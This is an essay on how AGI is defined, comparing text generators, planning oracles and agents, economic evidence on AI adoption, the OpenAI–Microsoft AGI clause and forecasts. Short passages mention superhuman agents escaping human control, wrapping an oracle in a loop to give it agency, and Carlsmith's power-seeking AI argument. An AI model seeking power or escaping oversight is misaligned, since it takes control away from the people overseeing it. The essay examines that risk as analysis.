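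This is an effective test of sensory requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100 points for AGI and give 10 each to visual and auditory processing, so Keller could have scored at most 80. But the test gives no reason to reject a planning requirement, because Keller wrote books and campaigned for political causes, which both take planning. A definition that requires planning includes her but still excludes Martin's text generator.

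Philosophy Bear anticipated that some definition of general intelligence might include Keller but exclude Great Palm, and answered that the range of tasks one can do through text is vast enough to count as general. That may be so, but the range includes running a project by email, which Great Palm couldn't do. The post invited readers to suggest other tasks it couldn't do.

One reader replied that the biggest missing piece was agency, because a language model doesn't decide what to write next. Another answered that if people interacted with the model constantly, it would produce output constantly, which would not be importantly different from acting unprompted. A sceptic objected that the Earth also responds constantly to what people do, and nobody calls it intelligent. The exchange is about whether a model starts unprompted, but an engineer could make it do so by connecting it to a timer,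 which suggests that starting unprompted takes little intelligence.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues want to build a highly intelligent system with no agency, mainly because they think superhuman agents could escape human control. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. They regard planning as a kind of reasoning, so it belongs under intelligence. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence, no goals, and as few affordances as possible.

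The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories about the causes of what people have observed and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be true. Suppose there are two theories about a disease. The first has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90 per cent chance that a drug will work, and the second has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20 per cent chance. The system should answer

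0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

Given the theories, each question has only one correct answer, so an ideal version of the system could not choose an answer for the effect it might have on people. It would also retain nothing from one question to the next.

Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI could suggest hypotheses and help design experiments. They accept that many human tasks require agency, and they don't claim that it could replace people everywhere. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show that the design works, but it is evidence that some leading researchers regard intelligence and agency as separable in principle.

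They also explain how easily somebody could put the two back together. A user could ask the system what to do to achieve some goal, do it, report what happened and ask again. Imagine someone building a hospital who considers five possible next steps at each of ten stages. For each step, they ask how likely the hospital is to open on time if they take it and act sensibly afterwards. The whole project takes

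5 × 10 = 50

questions. The answers supply the estimate of success that was missing from Kokotajlo's comparison with AlphaZero. A system that could answer all 50 well would already have the intellectual part of agency, and a short program could do the asking.

### Two oracles and a game player

An oracle might draw up a sound ten-year plan for a hospital, and revise it when people report problems, but never do anything itself. Chen and colleagues' analogy fits it exactly. It also meets most of the requirements behind the case for agency, because it can plan and work out how to achieve goals, and it could work independently if someone added tools and a loop. If it knew as much about other subjects, the only reasons to deny that it is generally intelligent would be that it has no goals of its own or does not learn from its own experience. Requiring either seems too strict, as it would also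 rule out a brilliant consultant who only ever gave advice.

If the oracle cannot draw up the plan, it is the text generator that Martin described in 2020, and the analogy with Delphi fails because Chen and colleagues' oracle gives accurate answers. If asked how to build the hospital, Martin's text generator will give a bad answer, perhaps a fluent list of sensible steps that conflict with one another. People can discover this fault without letting it act. It lacks the ability to think something through, so the examples of Hawking and Keller do not support the claim that it is generally intelligent.

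Chen and colleagues could still argue that nobody can do everything, and that a machine with one large gap may be general enough. That is a separate argument, and it is harder to make when the gap is planning, because so many other tasks involve it. Their own conclusion is less exposed to this problem because it concerns the models of 2026, which plan far better than GPT-3 did.

The reverse case is an agent that can pick up almost any new video game in a few minutes. It tries the controls, invents manoeuvres and pursues a high score for hours, but it can't read and knows nothing about chemistry, law or other people. Sutton would have good reason to call it intelligent, and it would do well on Legg and Hutter's measure, which rewards success in many simple environments. Few people would call it a human-level general intelligence, because it can't even begin many kinds of problem. Acting is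 clearly not enough for general intelligence, but anyone who thinks the text generator is general because it can discuss so many topics would have to explain why a wide range of topics counts for more than a wide range of environments.

### Generality by degrees

One response is to reject a yes-or-no answer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend a "multidimensional scorecard", though they also see a real discontinuity between narrow and general systems. Todd treats generality and capability as continuous scales, on which any threshold is ultimately arbitrary, though the human level is a natural choice. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for classing systems only as narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026),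 a reply to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

This approach lets people who disagree about the word "AGI" agree on a description. Martin's text generator is at human level in language, far below it in planning, and never starts anything by itself. The description doesn't determine how much the weakness in planning matters to the whole. Suppose evaluators score ten abilities from 0 to 1, where 1 is the human level, and the text generator scores 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on planning. There are several ways to combine the scores:

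- The ordinary average is (9 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.91.
- The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.79.
- The lowest score is 0.1.

Averaging scores across abilities makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Using the lowest score makes sense for work that fails whenever any part of it fails, as a construction project often does. Most work is somewhere in between, and the right method depends on the work.

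The average also depends on which abilities the evaluators choose to list. If they replaced planning with three separate abilities, such as scheduling, running errands and long-term strategy, and the text generator scored 0.1 on each, its average would fall from 0.91 to 0.78 even though the generator itself had not changed.

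## Transformative but not general, and general but not transformative

All of these averages measure a system's abilities, not its effect on the world. A collection of narrow programs might change the world even if none of them is general. A machine as able as a person might change very little because it costs too much to run.

### Many services and no general system

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, examines the narrow programs in detail. He describes advanced AI as a growing set of services "in which agency is optional". Each service does a bounded job and returns a result. His main example is translation, where the job ends once the text is translated. A superb translator might need extensive knowledge of law, chemistry and psychology, but it would not need to plan anything beyond the document.

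Drexler thought that such services could come to cover nearly all work because they would speed up AI research. That research consists of human tasks, so if advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks, the research will go faster too. Improvement would happen across a field of tools and laboratories, as it does now, and wouldn't require a program that rewrites itself. People would decide what to build, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

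Drexler counted the whole collection as general intelligence, so this is not quite "very transformative AI but not AGI". The collection includes a service that develops new services, so it can take on tasks that nobody has automated yet. Each service is narrow but together they are general, much as a hospital can do more than any one of its employees. The collection also contains agents, since some customers will want them. Drexler's argument therefore supports the claim that a transformation doesn't require one general agent, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI could transform the world without any system that plans.

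Martin's text generator is a better example. In an election, a dozen campaign staff could decide whom to approach and what to promise, and the generator could write ten million personal letters. In a software company, engineers could choose the product and the generator could write the code. In both cases people do the planning and act on the text, as scientists would if they used the generator for research.

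### How people limit a system that does not act

If people have to act on everything a system writes, their time and judgement limit its effect. Suppose an analyst spends 60 hours of a 100-hour project drafting and the other 40 deciding what to look into, checking the drafts and talking to the client. A text generator makes the drafting ten times faster, so the project takes 46 hours, and the analyst works

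1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2

times as fast. If the drafting took no time at all, the figure would rise only to 2.5. A much better text generator would hardly help this analyst unless it also reduced the other 40 hours.

The limit depends heavily on how much of the work is left to people.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
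| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human time |

A text generator that can't plan could still have an enormous effect where planning and checking are a small part of the work. Persuasion may be one example, because a political campaign could send ten million letters without its staff reading them all. But voters have limited attention, and generating text faster doesn't increase it.

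The calculation optimistically assumes that checking takes no longer than before. If the analyst needed 10 extra hours to find the machine's mistakes, the project would take 56 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.8.

### Code written and software released

The best measurements of this effect so far come from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; "sync" agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and "async" agents, which work on a task alone.

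The table gives output with all three kinds of tool as a multiple of output without them. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer records together, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the main version.

| Stage of production | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
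| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits thus rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, but this comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that there is no estimate of the effect of async agents on releases, because these agents can't release software themselves. With only autocomplete and sync agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, still far more than the 30 per cent rise in releases.

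Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who review, combine and release the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for reviewing. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the next stage's output by no more than

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the supply of code rises by 1 per cent. If θ were 0.6, the limit would be

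0.4^(−1/3) ≈ 1.36

or a gain of 36 per cent. This is much less than the analyst's 2.5 times because the formula holds the reviewers' effort fixed, while the analyst moves the hours saved on drafting to other work. Demirer and colleagues accept that real developers would also move some of their time.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have been about to start a busy period anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching developers on their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. One randomised trial they cite found that agentic tools made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive, while other research found gains of 35 to 40 per cent. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use.

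A faster release process might not be enough either. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase in any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find the good ones.

### A human-level writer at $200 a page

A question on LessWrong described the opposite case, a GPT-6 that is general but expensive. It can answer questions that need long chains of reasoning, write original proofs and programs, and advise on plans, roughly as well as the best material it has read. Each page costs $200 because the model needs a giant computing cluster. This model is closer to the oracle that draws up a sound ten-year plan than to Martin's text generator, so a definition of AGI that doesn't require autonomy could well include it.

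Whether $200 a page is expensive depends on whom GPT-6 replaces. One respondent estimated that a mathematician costs about $100,000 a year and publishes at most about 100 pages, or at least $1,000 a page, which makes GPT-6 much cheaper. But someone who earns $40 an hour and writes a page of a routine report each hour costs only $40 a page, a fifth of GPT-6's price. GPT-6 would therefore put mathematicians out of work but not most office workers, at least until its price fell.

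The comparison also depends on which pages the customer pays for. Today's models often write out a great deal of reasoning before they answer. If GPT-6 needed 20 pages of working for each page of proof, and charged for all of them, the proof would cost

21 × $200 = $4,200

a page, and the mathematician would be the cheaper option.

One commenter said that even $20,000 would be reasonable for an encyclopedia page that millions of people read. Another suggested buying ideas for better language models, which could make the next model cheaper or more capable. A sceptical commenter had trouble imagining when anyone would pay $20,000, and expected the world to change little until the price fell. The person who asked the question thought that less than two years at $20,000 might be enough to put the future beyond human control.

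### How quickly the price could fall

Real language models have never been this expensive. In 2023 OpenAI charged about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4's output, or roughly 4 cents a page. The scenario still helps us work out how long a very expensive AGI would stay expensive.

*What if AGI is Free?* (2025) quotes an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He contrasted this with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. The table shows how long GPT-6's cost would take to fall to the office worker's $40 a page, and then to $2, at each rate.

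| Rate of decline | From $200 to $40 | From $200 to $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 8 months | 2 years |
| Half every 18 months | 3.5 years | 10 years |

Altman sells AI, and his figure is for prices, which can be below cost if a company sells at a loss to win customers. The figure also describes how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, and researchers disagree about whether the newest abilities are getting more expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in a post that compares what successive models cost with what a person costs on tasks at each model's 50 per cent time horizon, and finds no increase in the ratio. Even when a model's spending is capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, or about $3 on a $100 task, the horizon still doubles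 about every three months.

The first AGI might well be too expensive for most work if Ord is right, but it would probably be cheap from the start if Redwood Research is right and its result extends beyond the tasks in METR's tests. If price is the only thing keeping an AGI from changing the world, that is unlikely to last long unless the price falls as slowly as Moore's law would suggest.

### Measured effects so far

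AI is already cheap enough for much office work, but most US firms still don't use it. The Federal Reserve (2026), using a Census Bureau survey, put adoption at about 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025. By July 2026 it had reached 21.7 per cent, according to an analysis of the same survey in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the survey then asked about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

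Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the share of firms using AI understates how common it is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that around the end of 2025, 18 per cent of firms used AI, and these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Two-thirds of them used AI only to help people with their tasks. Just 2 per cent of firms had reduced employment because of AI.

Workers report modest savings of time. In Census data described in Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026), 31 per cent of those who had used AI in the previous week thought it had saved them one or two hours. Another 15 per cent said three to four hours, and 15 per cent said more. Someone who saves two hours in a 40-hour week works

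40 / 38 ≈ 1.05

times as fast, which is a welcome gain but nothing like an industrial revolution.

These savings have been slow to show up in profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. The share whose organisations were expanding AI across the business rose from 38 to 44 per cent in a year, and 80 per cent said AI had made them more productive. But the share who saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit stayed at about 37 per cent.

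In a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, 89 per cent reported that AI had no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025, according to the Japanese news site @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the following three years.

These surveys all rely on what people believe about AI's effects, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Still, the surveys all indicate that AI had not transformed the economy by mid-2026 in anything like Karnofsky's sense. They are weak evidence about what comes next, partly because the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026 and models have improved a great deal since.

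### Slow adoption and the last human step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace of change depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology among people and organisations, than on what AI can do. This view would explain the survey results. A company that buys an AI system still has to reorganise its work, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, and better models do little to speed this up.

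Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, made a related case in 2023. They noted that output per person in the world's leading economy has never had a trend growth rate above 3 per cent a year, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. They imagined an economy that produces only essays and buildings, and suggested that making writing 100 times faster might merely double its size. The number is about right if the economy spends half its working time on writing:

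1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

Research has the same problem. If a project consists of reading papers and moving fluids between test tubes, a machine that reads instantly still leaves a person to move the fluids. Ramani and Wang add that experts leave much of what they know unwritten, so a system trained on text would lack that knowledge.

Those who expect explosive growth can accept nearly all of this. Their argument concerns an economy in which machines do every step, including the pipetting and the decision about what to try next. Trammell and Korinek showed that investment alone can keep growth high in such an economy. Slow adoption would also matter less, because a new company with hardly any employees could replace an old one that was still reorganising. Laws, scarce materials and experiments that take years would still slow growth. But three centuries of growth below 3 per cent are weak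 evidence about an economy that doesn't need workers, because no such economy has existed.

Ramani and Wang's argument is also a problem for the phrase "very transformative AI but not AGI". If growth on the scale of the industrial revolution requires AI to take over every essential step, a text generator that leaves the planning to people can't produce that growth alone. Ramani and Wang thought AI could be transformative in the way the internet was, which is closer to the lower level Martin had in mind.

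At Karnofsky's level, far fewer systems could fit one label without the other. A set of services that covered every task, including planning and developing new services, would be general intelligence by Drexler's standard. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in all labour tasks. It is hard to see how such technology could leave the economy much as it was unless it were expensive, scarce or illegal.

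The remaining possibility is AI that does nearly everything but leaves a small, essential part to people. It might make the economy 20 times larger without being general, if people's share of the work fell to 5 per cent. Drexler thought people could keep control without slowing the research much, by setting goals and monitoring results from outside its fast-moving part. This would work if a few hours of direction were enough for any amount of research, but not if a person had to check every result, as is still the case with most code.

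### Chatbots, agents and the evidence about agency

Comparing firms that use chatbots with firms that use agents might show whether agency is necessary for large effects. Chatbots are much more common. In McKinsey's survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of chatbots across the business, compared with about 20 per cent for agents. In a Goldman Sachs survey of owners who had attended its small-business programme, 86 per cent of those using AI used standalone chatbots and 18 per cent used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). These owners are not typical of small businesses, but the pattern is consistent with the Census data, in which most workers use AI to help with ordinary tasks.

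So people who ask for text and then act on it themselves probably account for much of the time that AI has saved so far. This doesn't show that Martin's text generator, which cannot plan, would save as much time, because a chatbot in 2026 may run on a model that developers have trained to reason and plan. A firm that uses only chatbots may still be getting plans from them.

Autocomplete is a cleaner example of a system that only returns text. In Demirer and colleagues' data, it increased releases by 10 per cent, while sync agents increased them by 20 per cent. Agency may explain part of the difference, but the agents also ran on newer and better models, and the tools' effects grew around the time of major model launches. Demirer and colleagues didn't analyse chatbots separately because developers use them on too many platforms to track.

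Comparisons over time have a similar problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that people began publishing new software packages faster after coding agents spread in early 2025, but warns that this doesn't prove the agents caused the increase. Developers who don't use agents are also getting harder to find. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found coding agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample of new projects.

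A randomised trial could separate the two influences. Researchers would give the same model to two groups of firms, one group through a chat window and the other with tools and permission for the model to act, and compare the firms' sales a year later. Even a clear result would apply only to firms where people still check and release the work, so it couldn't show what would happen to growth if people no longer had to.

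## What depends on the choice of definition

People who sign a contract or make a bet about AGI have to agree beforehand on what will count as AGI, while economists can wait years for better evidence about agency. For nearly seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on an agreed definition of AGI.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced plans to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which left AGI outside the deal. It described AGI as "like a tool" with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach, able to reach world-expert level in more fields than any one person. This description doesn't require AGI to start work unprompted or carry out tasks, so a system that only answers questions would fit it if it were knowledgeable enough.

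The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI was stricter. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement requires "a highly autonomous system" and otherwise follows OpenAI's charter almost word for word. The par-human text generator would therefore have failed this test, as it fails the charter's. An oracle that could plan would have been a harder case, because OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it was able to work autonomously, while Microsoft's could have argued that it had never been allowed to.

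CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's own account of its structure: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI system, so OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration that its own board was entitled to make.

A later test was reportedly based on profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, that total was about $100 billion.

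A text generator could pass a test like this without planning anything. Suppose 300 million people subscribed to it and each brought in $5 of profit a month. That comes to $18 billion a year, and

100 / 18 ≈ 5.6 years

would be enough. Several companies have earned $100 billion from products that nobody would call intelligent. The profit test is a definition by effects, like Karnofsky's, but its threshold is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. The phrase "only when" leaves it unclear whether the companies meant profit to replace the 2019 definition or to be an extra condition. If it was an extra condition, the text generator's lack of autonomy would still have ruled it out.

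By 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's consent. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* puts the cost of missing the deadline for this change at up to $10 billion. In their October deal, Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030.

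The announcement didn't name the panel's members or the standard they would apply. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly confirmed that the contractual definition "remains the same". If that meant the 2019 wording, a panel would have rejected the text generator as AGI, but applying the profit test would have required accounting expertise more than AI expertise.

The two companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and that its own licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same and traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud,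 so the companies seem to have dropped the clause for commercial reasons, not because they had settled what AGI was. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), there is no longer a panel, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

| Version | Test for AGI | Could the par-human text generator have triggered it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Highly autonomous, and better than people at most valuable work | No |
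| 2023 agreement, as reported | Able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Yes, if profit was the only test |
| October 2025 | Unpublished; a panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not under the 2019 wording |
| April 2026 | None | No system can |

### Two forecasts of "general" AI

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two well-known questions about general AI. One is about the first "weakly general" system, and the other is about the first "general AI system". An earlier version of the "weakly general" question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the same kind of system AGI, so old and new headlines about "AGI forecasts" may refer to different questions. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, has a copy of the "general AI system" question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same criteria.

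A system must meet all four criteria for a question to resolve.

| Subject | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Requires action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | No, only replies |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | No |
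| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | No |
| Acting | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | Yes |

Each question has one criterion that requires action, so the human-level text generator would fail both. It would also struggle with the images and audio. Both questions require a single "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress with the model car. A bundle of specialised programs doesn't count, which rules out most versions of Drexler's collection of services.

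In February 2026, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School counted three of the four criteria for "weakly general AI" as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Only the Atari game was left, so by his count existing models fell short of the definition only in agency.

The count is generous, however. Mollick credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, but in OpenAI's own paper it scored below 80 per cent on Winogrande, the harder set that Metaculus mentions. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, and it fooled most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. But *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued that this criterion is the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the machine fail. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the Metaculus question's author and two AI experts vote.

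In Metaculus' list of questions on 26 July 2026, the median forecast was 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, a gap of a little over four years. Both questions require a system to act, so the gap doesn't measure how long forecasters expect agency to take. The first question involves playing an Atari game, where the system chooses from a short, fixed list of moves and can start again after dying. The second involves a robot, which has to handle small parts that it can drop or break.

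The criteria could account for the whole gap. The model car alone might do so, because the question can't resolve until the slowest criterion is met. If forecasters were certain that a system would meet the other three by 2032, the median for the whole question would be the median for the car. The two-hour Turing test might also be responsible, and the published medians aren't enough to tell which. Metaculus could find out by asking the same people for a date without the car criterion.

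Forecasts also differ widely for reasons other than the definition. In June, Metaculus showed a range from November 2026 to March 2032 for weakly general AI alone, which is wider than the gap between the two questions. On Manifold, the expected date for the first general AI system was 2036, more than three years after Metaculus' median, although the criteria were the same. That market is small, and the two figures may come from different months. An expected date is also a mean, so a few bets on the late 21st century push it later than a median. All these forecasts are opinions, and the July medians predate GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can work out unfamiliar games seems to have much of what *Montezuma's Revenge* requires, though the Atari game must be played in real time.

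### Better than professionals in every occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, got a much later date. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's demanding definition requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

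The condition is easy to overlook. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combining the two medians gives a rough chance of

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

that it arrives by 2050. The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050.

Robots can't explain why this date is 18 years after Metaculus' date for the first general AI system, because the institute leaves physical occupations out and Metaculus requires a model car. The word "every" probably explains much more. Suppose there were 100 occupations and AI had a 99 per cent chance of outperforming the professionals in each one by some date. If the chances were independent, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be

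0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A better model helps with many jobs at once, so requiring AI to do every job delays AGI less than it would if progress in each job were independent. But one occupation that is hard to automate is still enough to delay it. Project management alone would exclude the text generator, although the definition never mentions planning.

The two groups of forecasters may also disagree about the pace of progress. In another 2026 report, the institute acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating that pace.

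### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the disagreement shifted from future systems to an existing one. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and claimed on its launch page that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". This claim about a test is weaker than a claim to have built AGI. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, but some people in the public discussion concluded that it was.

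A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 removes an important objection for anyone who shares Martin's definition. But the games contain no law, chemistry or conversation, and none lasts for years, so a system could solve them all and still resemble the game player that can't read.

Both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's 99.9 per cent. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 54.9 points in the Standard harness, and the harness with OpenAI's memory features added 37.2 points to Astra's score. The Next Web's headline, which said the result came from "a harness, not the model", is therefore too strong.

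Which score to use depends on what one wants to know. Somebody comparing models should hold the software fixed, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. A customer will use the model and the software together, and Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating systems in that form. Crediting the whole system would be misleading if the software contained hints about the games, because the score would partly reflect the programmers' knowledge. But OpenAI's memory features would be useful for almost any long task, so it seems reasonable to credit the system for results that rely on them, just as we credit a person who solves a puzzle using their own notes.

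A developer who announces AGI should therefore specify whether the name covers the model alone or the model together with its software.

Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported on 7 September in an article headed *AGI has arrived*. He has good grounds under his definition, which requires a person's resourcefulness and reliability, since a score on small video games provides little evidence of either. Someone who accepts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition could reply that models were already AGIs in 2023, so Astra's score three years later did not mark the arrival of AGI. More tests of Astra won't settle this disagreement about definitions.

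### Other terms for advanced AI

Some people who run AI companies have criticized the term AGI. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Altman called it "not a super useful term", a few months before signing a contract that depended on it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". By then OpenAI had stopped describing AGI as a sudden event and called the first AGI one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

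Some people and organisations avoid the term "AGI" by choosing one that matches their own concerns. Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" because it was deciding where to give money and cared about the size of the effects. Dario Amodei preferred "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) because he found "AGI" imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. His term requires agency, so it excludes the par-human text generator. It refers to a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can also complete tasks lasting days or weeks autonomously, asking questions when necessary.

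"APS-AI" makes agency explicit. Joseph Carlsmith introduced the idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and the letters stand for three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as science, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
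- Strategic awareness: its model represents reasonably accurately what it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith chose these properties because his argument depends on them. He was worried that a system might seek power as a means to some other goal, and a system that can't plan won't do that, however well it writes. The term also includes systems that aren't AGI. A program that planned brilliantly, understood power and excelled only at hacking would be APS-AI, and it would matter more for this kind of risk than a general text generator that can't plan.

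Carlsmith also treated the incentive to build APS systems as a separate premise. He put the chance that they would be feasible by 2070 at 65 per cent, and the chance of strong incentives to build them, if feasible, at 80 per cent. Kokotajlo had similarly suggested that the text generator would not remain harmless for long if developers had good reasons to turn it into an agent. "AGI" is a poor term to use in this argument because some definitions of it do not require planning.

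### The case for giving up "AGI" as a research goal

*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers stop organising their work around AGI. Besides criticising the term as vague, the paper argues that it creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and makes choices about values, such as which human abilities are worth copying, look technical. It adds that the term lets researchers put off saying what generality is for, which it calls "generality debt". The paper proposes that researchers instead pursue specific goals, accept that many goals are worthwhile, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

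Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is a good example of the illusion of consensus. The contract required AGI to have high autonomy, while OpenAI publicly described AGI as something like a tool. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even "AI that can match humans at most tasks" leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Martin and Kokotajlo could have had the same argument about tree search without using the term AGI, by describing the machine as "human-level at text but unable to plan".

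Morris and colleagues instead concluded from the confusion that researchers should say what they mean by AGI and measure its components, since many people in the field were pursuing it anyway. The history of language models also gives some support for having a general goal. A team trying only to improve translation would have had little reason to build GPT-3, which learned to translate as a by-product of more general training. The best reply is that researchers can pursue general methods without defining an end point. This is persuasive for a laboratory choosing its next experiment, but less so for forecasters and governments, who often need to know when AI will be able to do most of what people do and will want a short name for that level of ability.
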